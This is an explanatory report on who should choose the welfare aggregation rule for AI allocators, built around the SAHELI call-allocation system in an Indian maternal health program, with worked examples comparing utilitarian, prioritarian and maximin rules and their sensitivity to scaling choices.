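# Who should choose the welfare rule in an AI allocator: operators, designers or regulators

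## What an AI allocator is, and the three rules it can follow

An AI allocator is software that decides, or ranks, who receives a limited resource, such as a health worker's phone call or a donor kidney. To do this, it has to compare outcomes that benefit different people. An aggregation rule, which economists call a social welfare function, turns the welfare of many people into one ranking of outcomes. Philosophers and economists argue mostly over three of these rules. The utilitarian rule picks the outcome with the largest sum of welfare. The prioritarian rule picks the largest sum after giving more weight to gains for people who are worse off. Maximin picks the outcome in which the worst-off person or group is best off. These rules can select different people for the same phone call, even with the same data, so whoever chooses the rule helps decide who goes without.

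### SAHELI, an allocator for phone calls

SAHELI chose which mothers in mMitra, an Indian health program, got a call from a health worker. mMitra, which belongs to the maternal and child health nonprofit ARMMAN, sends pregnant women and new mothers short recorded voice messages with advice matched to the stage of the pregnancy or the age of the baby. About 90% of the mothers live below the World Bank's international poverty line. Roughly 22% drop out within three months, according to *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026), a review of the whole project. A live call can bring a mother back, sometimes just by moving the messages to an hour when she has the phone. But *Expanding impact of mobile health programs* (Verma, Singh and colleagues, 2023) reports that health workers could make only 1,000 calls a week, while about 20,000 new mothers enrolled each month. SAHELI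 went into regular use in April 2022 and served more than 350,000 mothers.

The allocator uses a model called a restless multi-armed bandit. The name comes from slot machines, where a gambler with a few coins must decide which arms to pull. Here each mother is an arm and a call is a pull. "Restless" means that a mother's state can change from week to week even if nobody calls her.

Each week the software classifies every mother as "engaging" if she listened to at least one message that week for more than 30 seconds, and "not engaging" otherwise. Health workers can make at most K calls, far fewer than the number of mothers, N. The model uses four probabilities for each mother: her chance of engaging next week from either state, with and without a call. These are unknown for a newly enrolled woman, so the model predicts them from her registration details (such as age, schooling, income and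 who owns the phone) and the records of earlier participants. The reward is 1 for a mother who is engaging and 0 for one who is not. The aim is to allocate calls to maximize the expected long-run total of these rewards, with later weeks counting somewhat less.

Computing the best plan exactly is hopeless for thousands of mothers, because every call to one uses up a slot that another could have had. SAHELI relies on a shortcut that the mathematician Peter Whittle proposed in 1988. Suppose the planner earns a small subsidy λ each time it leaves a mother uncalled. Her Whittle index is the smallest subsidy at which calling her and not calling her come out equally good:

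W(s) = inf { λ : Q_λ(s, no call) = Q_λ(s, call) }

Here s is her current state and Q_λ is the long-run reward from each action, including the subsidy. If a call would help a mother a lot, only a large subsidy can justify not calling her. The index therefore works as a priority score, and the K mothers with the highest scores go on the week's list.

In an invented example that looks only one week ahead, a call would raise Asha's chance of engaging from 10% to 60%, Bina's from 75% to 80% and Chitra's from 5% to 15%. Their scores are the increases, 0.50, 0.05 and 0.10, so a single call goes to Asha. Chitra is the least likely of the three to engage, with or without a call, yet she will keep waiting if every week brings someone like Asha. Killian, Jain and colleagues (2023) warn in *Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* that a person who would benefit but looks slightly less efficient "may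 never receive budget".

### What the trials found

ARMMAN and its research partners ran three large randomized trials. *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Mate, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) reports the earliest, which divided 23,003 mothers into three groups and followed them for seven weeks. The first group got only the calls that mothers requested. In the second, health workers also called about 225 mothers a week in order of enrollment. In the third, they called the same number but chose the mothers with the highest index. The researchers counted "engagement drops", meaning falls from a mother's starting state, added up over the weeks. The first group had 1,944 of them. Calling in order of enrollment prevented 101, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.740). Calling by index prevented 622, or 32% (p = 0.044). The difference between the two ways of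 calling is significant only at the 10% level (p = 0.098).

In the opening week, all the index's calls went to mothers who were not engaging. These mothers came from four clusters with a high predicted chance of success, out of the 40 into which the model sorted people. The enrollment-order calls reached 20 clusters.

The next trial, with 9,000 mothers, tested a newer way of training the model, called decision-focused learning. The older method makes the predictions as accurate as possible and then ranks the mothers, while the newer one tunes the predictions to produce a better call list. For six weeks, health workers called 300 mothers a week in each of two groups, one for each method, and a third group got no such calls. In the 2026 review, Verma and colleagues report that the newer method cut engagement drops by 31% and the older one by 10%.

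Those percentages need careful interpretation because standard statistical tests assume that people's results are independent, whereas whether one mother gets a call depends on everybody else's index. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Index-Based Treatment Allocation* (Boehmer, Nair and colleagues, 2024) presents an analysis that accounts for this dependence. It compares the mothers who got calls with the mothers in the control group whom the same ranking would have picked. Averaged over all 1,800 mothers on a group's list, the benefit of a call was statistically borderline for the newer allocation method and could not be distinguished from zero for the older one. The benefit was clear for mothers whom the newer method picked in the early weeks. This makes sense because there were enough calls for 1,800 of the 3,000 mothers, and the later calls went to women further down the ranking.

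Both trials measured listening. Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Listenership*, asked whether calls also changed what mothers knew and did. They randomized 34,453 mothers in three monthly intakes, and interviewers who did not know which group a woman belonged to later put 23 questions to a subset. The researchers highlight three improvements, all from the first two intakes:

| Survey item | Without a call | With a call | p |
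|---|---|---|---|
| Still taking calcium pills after the birth | 24.4% | 30.6% | 0.041 |
| Still taking iron pills after the birth | 23.4% | 28.3% | 0.098 |
| "Correct" answer on the baby's birth weight | 76.6% | 83.6% | 0.008 |

This evidence is thin. With 23 questions, about one should pass the usual 5% threshold by luck, and the iron result does not pass it. The birth-weight question counted an answer of 2.5 kg or more as correct, so it partly measures whether the baby was a healthy size, and 99% of mothers in both groups said they knew the weight. The group with calls included only women who had picked up the health worker's call, but the comparison group was not filtered this way. The third intake showed no significant difference, which the researchers attributed to listening that was already high. So the calls do raise listening, at least for the mothers at the top of the list, and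 may improve health somewhat.

### A total is already a rule

Killian and colleagues write the standard objective of a restless bandit as the expected value of a double sum, which adds the reward R of each mother's state over all N mothers and all weeks. The utilitarian ranking in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* scores an outcome x as w₁(x) + … + w_N(x), where each w is one person's well-being. If the rewards replace the w's, the two formulas match, apart from the extra sum over weeks. Verma and colleagues, who built SAHELI, likewise say in their 2023 paper that the planner should maximize the total reward, which they equate with the number of mothers in the engaged state. A week of listening adds 1 to the total whether the mother is a graduate with her own phone or a woman who cannot read and borrows her husband's.

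SAHELI therefore followed a utilitarian rule, applied to a proxy for welfare. It added up listening because nobody can observe welfare every week. ARMMAN had earlier evidence that regular listening improves mothers' knowledge and care, though even a sensible proxy can fail.

None of this required anyone to hold a view about utilitarianism. An optimizer needs a single number to maximize. When the outcome concerns thousands of people, a formula called an aggregation rule has to combine their results into that number. Software that optimizes therefore has such a rule from the day it starts, even if nobody has discussed it. A queue or a lottery doesn't need one because it doesn't compare outcomes (calling in order of enrollment was a queue).

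At ARMMAN, part of that discussion came afterwards. Jain, Varakantham and colleagues interviewed the staff for *IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health* (2024) and learned that the algorithm was giving similar priority to mothers at very different risk of complications. ARMMAN scores risk from 0 to 3, adding a point each for low schooling, low income and not owning a phone. In data from a 2021 deployment, a large share of the calls went to women who scored 0 or 1. The staff thought this was wrong because those women had other resources.

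Later data look better. ARMMAN wanted SAHELI to favor mothers with less income and less schooling, and Verma and colleagues tested after deployment whether it did. Women with little or no formal education made up 5.5% of those called, compared with 2.8% of those enrolled. The two findings come from different groups of mothers, so both can be right. In both cases, the reward had no term for income, schooling or risk, so any tilt toward or away from poorer mothers was a by-product of whom the model predicted would respond. That tilt could reverse with a different intake, without any change to the code.

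### The rules in formulas

Adler's *Social Welfare Functions and Health Policy* sets out the general framework. It represents each possible outcome of a decision as a list of numbers, w₁, …, w_N, which measure the lifetime well-being of everyone concerned and can be compared between people. A social welfare function is a rule for ranking these lists.

The utilitarian rule ranks by the plain sum:

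w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N

The prioritarian rule passes each number through a function g before adding:

g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(w_N)

The function must be strictly increasing, so that more welfare always raises the score, and strictly concave, so that each further unit raises it by less. A common choice carries the name of the economist Anthony Atkinson:

g(w) = w^(1−γ) / (1−γ), and g(w) = log w when γ = 1

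The priority parameter γ sets how much extra weight the worse off get. At γ = 0 the function is just w, and the rule is utilitarian again. Above 0, a small gain to someone at level w counts in proportion to w^(−γ). If one person has half the welfare of another, a small gain to the worse-off person counts 2^γ times as much as the same gain to the other, which is twice as much at γ = 1, four times at γ = 2 and about a thousand times at γ = 10. As γ grows, the worst-off person's gain outweighs everyone else's and the rule approaches maximin.

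The Atkinson function has stricter data requirements than the plain sum. It needs positive numbers, a meaningful zero so that "half the welfare" makes sense, and more than two levels. SAHELI's weekly record of zeros and ones would give g only two values, and the score would again depend only on how many mothers are engaging. Before a designer can give priority to anyone, the software needs a finer measure, such as the number of weeks a mother has listened or a welfare score that includes her income and health.

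Maximin ranks by the smallest number on the list:

min(w₁, w₂, …, w_N)

Maximin considers only the worst off, which leads to ties. It ranks the lists (2, 5, 9) and (2, 6, 6) equally. Leximin breaks the tie by comparing the second worst off, then the third if necessary, so it ranks (2, 6, 6) higher.

Any of these rules can apply to groups instead of individuals. Killian and colleagues built software that looks for the highest floor r* such that every group's value is at least r*. It hands out the budget one unit at a time, always to the group with the lowest average so far. They also tried maximizing the product of the groups' values, known as Nash welfare. Since the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, this is the prioritarian rule with γ = 1, applied to groups.

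Their paper has a small example in which the rules lead to different allocations. Two groups share two units of a resource. With b units, one group has a welfare of 2b + 1 and the other has 4(b + 1).

| Units to group 1 and group 2 | Welfare of group 1 and group 2 | Sum | Sum of logs (γ = 1) | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | 1 and 12 | **13** | 2.48 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 3 and 8 | 11 | **3.18** | 3 |
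| 2 and 0 | 5 and 4 | 9 | 3.00 | **4** |

Each rule picks a different row. The sum rule gives everything to the group that turns resources into welfare fastest, maximin gives everything to the group that starts with lower welfare, and the prioritarian rule splits the budget between them.

Nearly everyone in this debate accepts the Pareto principle, under which an outcome is better if it is better for at least one person and worse for nobody. The utilitarian and prioritarian rules satisfy it because a gain to anyone raises the score, and leximin satisfies it too. Plain maximin satisfies only a weaker version, under which an outcome is better if everybody gains, because a gain to someone other than the worst off leaves the minimum unchanged. The principle is useful for catching waste, but it gives no basis for choosing between the rules. In the table, every move from one row to another makes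 one of the groups worse off, so the principle does not rank any row above another.

### Who could set the rule

Four parties have a stake in an allocator. The operator is the organization that runs it, including its staff. In SAHELI, that is ARMMAN and its health workers. The designer builds the allocator or the model inside it, and SAHELI's designers were mainly researchers at Google and Harvard. A regulator is a public body that can set binding rules for allocators or for the resource they hand out. The recipients are the people who may get the resource or go without it, which in SAHELI are the mothers. AI companies use "operator" to mean a business that builds a product on their model, so they would use it for a firm that turned a language model into a tool for ranking patients. In this report, that firm is the designer, and the hospital that runs the tool is the operator.

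In practice these roles overlap. ARMMAN staff co-authored most of the SAHELI papers, and the decisions that shaped the call list had several sources. ARMMAN's experts helped define an engaged mother, while the practice of adding up rewards came with the restless bandit model. Designers and staff together lengthened the gap between calls to the same woman from three weeks to twelve, after pilot tests showed that early repeat calls did less good. After talks with ARMMAN, the designers also left out mothers who had not listened to a single message in six weeks. This was meant to skip wrong numbers and women who were not pregnant, but a filter like this can also remove a mother who has lost the use of a shared phone, and no aggregation rule can then help her.

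Public authorities had less influence. The designers followed responsible-AI principles from NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, which call for nondiscrimination on grounds such as caste and religion. ARMMAN collects data on neither. Such a principle restricts which traits may count against a person, but it doesn't settle whether the software should add up welfare, weight it or look only at the minimum. ARMMAN's and Google's own ethics boards reviewed the work. The mothers consented to take part and could request a call themselves, but neither gave them a say in how the software ranked them.

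A later system instead lets health workers pick the rule, and a public body could in principle fix one for every allocator of a given resource. Different parties could also decide different parts of the rule: what to count as welfare, whether to compare individuals or groups, which of the three rules to use, what value γ should take and whom to leave off the list. The question is how much operators, designers and regulators should each decide.

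## Work out what each rule would do with the welfare data at hand

The two-group example from Killian and colleagues can also show how much the chosen allocation depends on a rule's exact setting and on how the data measure welfare. With two whole units to share, giving both to group 2 produces welfare levels of (1, 12) for groups 1 and 2, giving one to each produces (3, 8), and giving both to group 1 produces (5, 4). The utilitarian rule picks (1, 12) and maximin picks (5, 4).

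### "Prioritarian" covers a range of answers

The prioritarian rule can agree with either of them or with neither, depending on the priority parameter γ. This table applies the Atkinson formula at three values of γ, and only the order within a column matters.

| Units to group 1 and group 2 | Score at γ = 0.25 | Score at γ = 0.5 | Score at γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | **9.93** | 8.93 | −1.083 |
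| 1 and 1 | 9.38 | **9.12** | −0.458 |
| 2 and 0 | 8.23 | 8.47 | **−0.450** |

To find where the choice changes, set the scores of two options equal. Giving both units to group 2 ties with one unit each when

1 + 12^(1−γ) = 3^(1−γ) + 8^(1−γ)

This happens at γ ≈ 0.42. (The equation also holds at γ = 1, but only because every term is then 1, and the rule uses a logarithmic formula at that value.) Giving each group one unit ties with giving both units to group 1 at γ ≈ 1.82. So the rule matches the utilitarian choice below 0.42, splits the units between 0.42 and 1.82, and matches maximin above 1.82. A policy that adopts "a prioritarian rule" without specifying γ therefore doesn't determine which of these three allocations to use.

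The Nash product is the case γ = 1. The three products are 12, 24 and 20, so the rule gives each group one unit. At this setting, equal percentage gains count equally, and Killian and colleagues' software uses this property to allocate units one at a time. The groups start with welfare of 1 and 4. The first unit would triple group 1's welfare or double group 2's, so it goes to group 1. The second would raise group 1's welfare from 3 to 5, a gain of two thirds, or double group 2's, so it goes to group 2. Maximin gives both units to group 1 because that group is still behind after the first unit, at 3 against 4.

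What γ would the public choose? Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, asked 2,068 British adults how valuable it is to raise someone's life satisfaction by one point on a scale from 0 to 10, depending on where the person starts. They fixed the step from 2 to 3 at 100. The median answer for the step from 9 to 10 was 49, and the curve that best fits the median answers has γ = 0.48. In the two-group example, that setting narrowly favors one unit each. (The example's 12 is off their scale, but dividing every score by the same number doesn't change the Atkinson ranking.)

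The margin is too small to rely on. Layard and Oparina's main analysis leaves out answers of zero. When they put those back, γ falls to 0.42, which is almost a tie. When they include the fixed step from 2 to 3, it falls to 0.39, and both units go to group 2. γ was 0.61 among respondents who found the questions completely clear, and slightly below zero among those who said the questions made no sense to them. Layard and Oparina also report that a smaller survey using gambles instead of direct questions found much stronger priority for the worst off. A survey can narrow the range for γ, but routine statistical decisions can still determine who gets the resource.

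Some of this sensitivity comes from the whole units. If the resource is something like hours of a health worker's time, the planner can adjust the shares smoothly. An extra hour brings group 1 two points of welfare and group 2 four, so the best division equalizes the weighted gains:

2 · w₁^(−γ) = 4 · w₂^(−γ), or w₂ / w₁ = 2^(1/γ)

Below a γ of about 0.28, group 2 still gets everything. At γ = 1, group 1 ends up at 3.5 and group 2 at 7, twice as well off. At γ = 2, group 2 is 1.4 times as well off as group 1. Maximin brings both groups to 4.67. An operator who has no sense of what γ = 2 means may well have a view on how far apart the two groups should end up.

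Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, use the same family of rules with a parameter p, which equals 1 − γ. They warn that small changes in p can lead to dramatically different policies. They propose a short list of policies, called a portfolio. For every value of p, at least one policy on the list must reach a set share of the best possible score. They tested this on ARMMAN's maternal health program, choosing from a fixed set of policies they had already trained. One policy reached at least 92% of the best score at every p, a portfolio of two reached 98%, and a portfolio of seven covered the whole range almost perfectly. In a simulated disaster with 12 clusters of neighborhoods, a single policy reached only 71%.

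In the two-group example, giving each group one unit is the safest single choice, since it reaches at least 75% of the best score at every γ. But policies with high scores can benefit different people. The three policies in Kim and colleagues' portfolio for the maternal health program, for example, affect women of different ages and levels of schooling quite differently. An operator's staff could discuss a list that short in an afternoon.

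### What balance cost in the simulations

Killian and colleagues also compared the rules in three simulated programs. Their baseline was the usual utilitarian policy, which ranks people by the Whittle index. They ran each simulation for 20 rounds and repeated it 25 times with different random draws. They measured balance with the Gini index of the groups' average results, where 0 means all groups do equally well and 1 means complete inequality.

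| Program | People, and units per round | Groups | Improvement in balance | Cost in total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 100 people; 10, 20 or 33 units | Five, by response | With 20 units, 20 times for maximin and 10 times for Nash | Almost none with 20 units; more for maximin with 33 |
| Maternal health | 200 people; 60 units | Three, by response to a call | 2 to 4 times | At most 15% |
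| Diabetes care | 300 people; 75 units | Six, by age and sex | 1.5 and 2.5 times for maximin in two of three versions | Virtually none in those two versions |

In the synthetic program, maximin starts to waste units when more are available. Groups A, B and C respond strongly to help, while people in D and E have a 40% chance of a good result each round with or without it. When units are scarce, A, B and C fall behind, so maximin helps them. With 33 units, it can lift A, B and C above D and E, and it then gives the remaining units to D and E, where they have no effect. The Nash version gives those units to A, B and C instead.

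The plain Nash product had a different problem, which nobody would have found by reading the formula. It gave far too much to group C, which has only five members, because one unit raises C's total by a larger percentage than it would raise the total of a group of 25. Dividing by group size does not help, because it multiplies every option's product by the same number. The designers fixed the bias by copying members of the smaller groups until all groups were the same size, solving that problem, and then scaling the budgets back.

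These results are encouraging, but they partly reflect how the designers built the programs. In the synthetic program, C responds only slightly less than A and B, so moving units to it loses little. The losses are larger in the two-group example, where group 2 gains twice as much from each unit. The Nash product loses 2 of 13 points (15%) and maximin loses 4 (31%). In the diabetes program, the background rates came from insurance claims and published dropout figures, but Killian and colleagues had to assume how much patients would benefit from responding to an intervention. They assumed a 25% improvement for the youngest age group and 75% for the oldest, so part of the imbalance that the fairer rules corrected came from these assumptions. Fairer rules lose much more when groups respond differently than when they respond alike, and an operator can find out whether its groups differ only from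 its own data.

### What the scores have to mean

Every calculation so far assumes that a score of 4 means the same thing for group 1 as for group 2, but often nobody has checked this. The next table shows the results of applying the rules again after changing the scores in ways that a different questionnaire or analyst might.

| Change to the scores | New welfare levels | Utilitarian | Nash product (γ = 1) | Maximin |
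|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 12), (3, 8), (5, 4) | Both to group 2 | One each | Both to group 1 |
| Add 10 to every score | (11, 22), (13, 18), (15, 14) | Both to group 2 | Both to group 2 | Both to group 1 |
| Add 10 to group 1 only | (11, 12), (13, 8), (15, 4) | Both to group 2 | Both to group 2 | Both to group 2 |
| Divide group 2's scores by 4 | (1, 3), (3, 2), (5, 1) | Both to group 1 | One each | One each |
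| Take the square root of every score | (1, 3.5), (1.7, 2.8), (2.2, 2) | One each | One each | Both to group 1 |

Adding 10 to every score doesn't change the utilitarian or maximin choice, because every sum rises by 20 and every minimum by 10, but it does change the Nash choice. Moving from 1 to 3 triples someone's welfare, while moving from 11 to 13 raises it by less than a fifth, so the Nash rule gives group 1's gain less weight. The switch points for γ move from 0.42 and 1.82 to about 1.36 and 5.7. Two analysts could cause this shift unintentionally if one put zero at the worst answer on a survey and the other put it at death. To fix the rule, a regulator would need to specify the zero point as well as γ.

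Dividing group 2's scores by 4 has the opposite effect. Every product falls to a quarter, so the Nash choice stays the same, but the utilitarian rule now gives both units to group 1. An analyst could make this change to correct for people in group 2 simply picking higher numbers on questionnaires.

Priority for the worse off can be hard to tell apart from the choice of welfare measure. At γ = 0.5, the prioritarian rule adds up the square roots of the scores. An analyst who thinks the square root of the score is the true measure of welfare can do the same sum and call it utilitarian. Layard and Oparina note that incomes are usually treated this way, with the curve reflecting that an extra dollar does less for a rich person and the rule being a plain sum. An allocator that takes the logarithm of income is therefore not necessarily giving priority to the worse off.

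Moving the zero point of the welfare scale can change whom a prioritarian rule helps, and programmers move it without thinking about this. Nebel (2021), in *Utils and Shmutils*, imagines two equally miserable people, Ann and Bob. A planner can give each of them one unit of welfare or give Bob three. If zero is the worst level in any available outcome, the options are (1, 1) and (0, 3), and a prioritarian rule with γ = 0.5 helps both. If the planner also has an option that makes both people worse off by 100 units, and zero moves to that new worst level, the original options become (101, 101) and (100, 103), and the rule helps only Bob. Machine-learning pipelines often rescale data so that the lowest value becomes 0. If an allocator then applies a prioritarian rule, one extreme record could change its choice between two other people.

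Another common practice is to compute log(1 + w), because some people score zero and log 0 is undefined. In the two-group example, this still gives each group one unit. But if the software first divides all the scores by 10, perhaps to count in tens of points, both units go to group 2. With log w, this rescaling would not change the allocation.

The Atkinson formula has a deeper problem with zero and negative scores. Nebel points out that it breaks down if a life worse than no life at all counts as negative. At γ = 3, for example, making a person with such a life even worse off would count as an improvement under the formula. He concludes that prioritarians should drop the Atkinson family and reconsider the requirement that led to it, that multiplying everyone's welfare by the same number should never change the ranking. An allocator that counts weeks of listening has no negative scores,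 so it can still use the formula once the designers have decided how to treat people at zero.

### Four levels of comparability

Shilov, Elokda and colleagues (2025), in *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control*, turn these observations into a method for engineers. The engineer first decides which comparisons between people the data support, then uses only a rule whose choices stay the same under any change to the data that preserves those comparisons. Drawing on older theorems in economics, they also require the rule to satisfy the weak Pareto principle and independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the ranking of two outcomes depends only on people's welfare in those two. They use costs, which the table below converts to welfare.

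| Level of comparability | Changes that must not matter | Comparisons that make sense | Rule permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal level | Stretching the scale in any way that keeps the order, the same way for everyone | Who is worse off | Maximin, with a mild extra fairness condition |
| Cardinal unit | A common multiplier, but a separate shift for each person | Who gains more | A weighted sum |
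| Cardinal full | A common multiplier and a common shift | Both of these | The average plus a correction for how far people are from it |
| Cardinal non-comparability | A separate multiplier and shift for each person | Only a person's own gains with each other | None, unless independence is relaxed |

A further condition, anonymity, requires the rule to ignore who has which welfare level. This makes the weights in the weighted sum equal, which gives the utilitarian rule. The earlier table of changes fits this scheme. Adding 10 to group 1 alone preserves all the meaningful information if only units are comparable, and it did not change the utilitarian choice. Taking square roots preserves it if only levels are comparable, and did not change the maximin choice.

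The prioritarian rule is missing from the list because it needs a fixed zero point, and all four levels allow the zero to shift. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* adds the level it needs, a ratio scale with full comparability, which allows only multiplying everyone's score by the same number. This is a demanding requirement for survey data. Layard and Oparina defend the assumption that steps on the life satisfaction scale are equal and comparable, partly because people who repeat the survey give about equally consistent answers wherever they are on the scale. But their formula also needs a true zero. If the scale ran from 1 to 11 instead of 0 to 10, the same median answers would give a γ of roughly 0.58 instead of 0.48.

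Full comparability does allow a compromise that needs no zero. Shilov and colleagues suggest a mix of the average and the position of the worst off, which for welfare is

average + k · (minimum − average), with k between 0 and 1

In the two-group example, this gives both units to group 2 for k below 1/3, one unit to each group for k between 1/3 and 1/2, and both to group 1 for k above 1/2. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change the allocation. The drawback is that people whom the decision doesn't affect can change the result. Suppose a third group has a welfare of 0.5 and the resource cannot reach it. The minimum is then 0.5 whatever the planner does, so only the average matters, and both units go to group 2 for any k below 1. Under a prioritarian sum, the third group would not have affected the allocation.

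This is an instance of a general result that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Deschamps and Gevers. It applies when the data support full comparability but no zero point, and unaffected people must not influence the ranking. The only rules that then satisfy a strong Pareto principle, anonymity and a weak fairness condition are leximin and rules that follow the utilitarian sum except perhaps in ties. Anyone who wants a rule in between has to defend a zero point or let unaffected people influence the ranking.

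When nothing is comparable between people, no rule satisfies both of Shilov and colleagues' conditions. They therefore let the ranking also depend on one fixed reference outcome, and the permitted rule then multiplies everyone's gains over that reference. If the reference is "no units", with welfare levels of (1, 4), one unit each gives gains of 2 and 4 and a product of 8. The other two options leave one group with no gain, so their product is 0. Rescaling either group's welfare separately cannot change that choice. But the rule no longer favors the worse off, since the answer would be the same if group 1 had started at 100 instead of 1. Killian and colleagues multiply welfare levels instead of gains, so group 1's low start counts. Shilov and colleagues permit that version only when all scores are positive and each scale has a fixed zero.

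Their irrigation example uses the product of gains. A farmer's benefit from water depends on the crop, the soil and the rain, and a regulator can't measure it, so they treat farmers' benefits as non-comparable. They also drop anonymity, because farmers hold different water rights. The rule then raises each farmer's gain to a power equal to the size of that farmer's rights. The unknown benefit per liter drops out of the calculation, and every farmer gets water in proportion to their rights, as many places already do.

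Matt, Shilov and Bolognani (2026), in *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment*, take the same view of households with solar panels, some of which must cut their output when the grid is full. They think it would take detailed calibration to show that a kilowatt is worth the same to every household, even though it is the same physical quantity in every home. They prefer to give each household the same fraction of its largest possible gain. In the two-group example, that again means one unit each, which gives group 1 two of its possible four points and group 2 four of its possible eight. They also show that an allocator should not simply minimize the Gini index, because that would mean choosing (1, 1) over (2, 1), which is leveling down.

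Shilov and colleagues also warn that if the zero point is arbitrary, only ratios of differences are meaningful. Moving from the utilitarian choice to maximin lowers total welfare by 31% in the original example, but by only 12% after adding 10 to every score. A statement such as "this policy keeps 90% of the largest possible gain" stays true after the shift because it compares two gains. Killian and colleagues summarize one of their diabetes results this way.

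Which level fits depends on what the scores measure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, comparisons are hardest to justify when welfare means pleasure, which only the person feeling it experiences directly, and easier when it means resources or what a person is able to do. Most allocators record something of the second kind, such as a week of listening or a blood sugar reading. An operator that wants a particular rule can also use Shilov and colleagues' method in reverse to work out what it would have to measure first.

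### A checklist for the data

1. What is one unit, and is it worth the same to everyone? Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, define people's welfare as comparable precisely when it is expressed in a common unit of measurement, so someone has to name that unit. If there is doubt, multiply one group's scores by a range of plausible factors and see when the choice changes. In the two-group example, the utilitarian choice holds unless group 2's scores overstate its welfare by more than a factor of 2. Maximin is more fragile here and changes once the true figures are less than three quarters of the recorded ones.

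2. Where is zero, and who put it there? The utilitarian rule and maximin can do without an answer as long as everyone's scale has the same one, but a prioritarian rule can't. Adler and Treich (2015), in *Prioritarianism and Climate Change*, list the choice of a ratio scale among the normative choices that the Atkinson form requires. It should therefore not be left to whoever cleans the data. The same person or body should set γ and the zero together, and should decide what happens to people who score zero.

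3. Does the rule compare individuals or groups? A group's average can hide members who do very badly. Killian and colleagues' software balances budgets between groups but then picks people inside each group by the Whittle index, so those who respond least may still never get a call. Group size matters too. Suppose the example's figures are averages and a unit is something that serves a whole group, such as a clinic session. Once group 1 has more than twice as many members as group 2, the utilitarian rule gives it both units, while maximin doesn't react to size at all. Rosenfeld and Xu (2025), in *Machine Learning Should Maximize Welfare, Not (Only) Accuracy*, stress that even an unweighted average makes a statement about how value should be distributed. An average over people and an average over groups make different ones.

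4. Over what period does the rule add up welfare, and does it judge forecasts or results? Imagine that the allocator tosses a coin to decide which group gets both units. The groups' expected welfare levels are (3, 8), exactly as with one unit each. A rule that looks at expected levels treats the two policies as equal. A rule that scores each possible result and then averages the scores does not: at γ = 1 the coin gets 2.74 and one unit each gets 3.18. Only the utilitarian rule is indifferent to the order of these steps. Kim and colleagues recommend working with expected levels when a policy runs many times and its benefits build up, and averaging the scores when a single run matters most. *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits* (2026) argues that the welfare of the actual course of events is what counts. The same arithmetic applies if the groups take turns from week to week. Scored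 weekly, taking turns looks unfair, but over two weeks it gives each group the same total as sharing. Philosophers usually apply these rules to welfare over a whole lifetime, while SAHELI recorded single weeks. A prioritarian rule that used weekly scores would favor a well-off mother who had a bad week over a poor one who had a good week.

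## Weigh the arguments for each rule

When the data have a common unit and a true zero, all three rules can be used, and the choice between them depends on moral arguments. Most of these arguments go back to the economist John Harsanyi and the philosophers John Rawls and Derek Parfit. Harsanyi defended the utilitarian rule, Rawls argued for maximin, and Parfit argued for giving priority to the worse off.

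### Two arguments for adding up welfare

Harsanyi's first argument asks us to judge a society as if we did not know which of its members we would be. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, gives this impartial observer the same chance, 1/N, of taking each person's place. The observer then picks the outcome with the highest expected utility, which is

(w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N) / N

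This is average welfare. If the number of people is fixed, the outcome with the highest average also has the largest sum, so the observer follows the utilitarian rule.

Rawls objected to using probabilities that do not rest on evidence. Harsanyi replied that nobody can avoid them. If you choose between a bet that pays $100 if a candidate wins and one that pays $100 if the candidate loses, you treat the candidate's chance of winning as at least one half or at most one half. He added that 1/N can also express the moral principle that everyone's interests have equal weight at the outset. This second answer suits an allocator better, since its designers know that they will not be among the recipients. But it is not enough to justify the sum, because the prioritarian rule and leximin also ignore who has which welfare level and so treat people equally in this sense too.

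His second argument is a theorem from 1955, which needs no imaginary observer. Adler and Holtug (2025), in *Notes to Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value*, list the premises of a simple version:

1. The decision maker ranks risky options by the expected value of their outcomes.
2. There is a measure of welfare that allows comparisons of levels and gains between people.
3. A risky option is worth its expected welfare to each person. (The name for this premise is Bernoulli.)
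4. If everyone has better prospects under one option, that option is better (Ex Ante Pareto).
5. It does not matter who has which welfare level (Anonymity).

The two-group example shows how these premises lead to the sum rule. If we treat each group as one person, we are comparing (1, 12) with (3, 8). A coin toss between (1, 12) and (12, 1) gives each person an expected welfare of 6.5, while a toss between (3, 8) and (8, 3) gives each 5.5. Both people have better prospects under the first toss, so it is better. By Anonymity, (1, 12) and (12, 1) are equally good, so a toss between them is exactly as good as (1, 12) for certain. Likewise, the second toss is as good as (3, 8) for certain. Therefore (1, 12) is better than (3, 8). The same steps work for any number of people and any two outcomes with different sums.

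The conclusion depends heavily on the third premise. Adler and Holtug point out that the same argument produces a prioritarian rule if the value of each person's prospect is instead the expected value of a concave function of welfare. If that function is the square root, the first toss is worth 2.23 to each person and the second 2.28, so (3, 8) ranks higher.

Rawls also objected to this premise because he thought that utilities of Harsanyi's kind, which economists infer from people's choices under risk, mainly reflect a taste for gambling and have no moral significance. Harsanyi replied that they measure how much things matter to people. Someone who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000 must value the $1,000 at least a thousand times as much as the $5. Whoever is right, SAHELI had no data on choices under risk. It added up weeks of listening, and the theorem supports that sum only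 if an extra week is worth the same, in Harsanyi's sense, to every mother.

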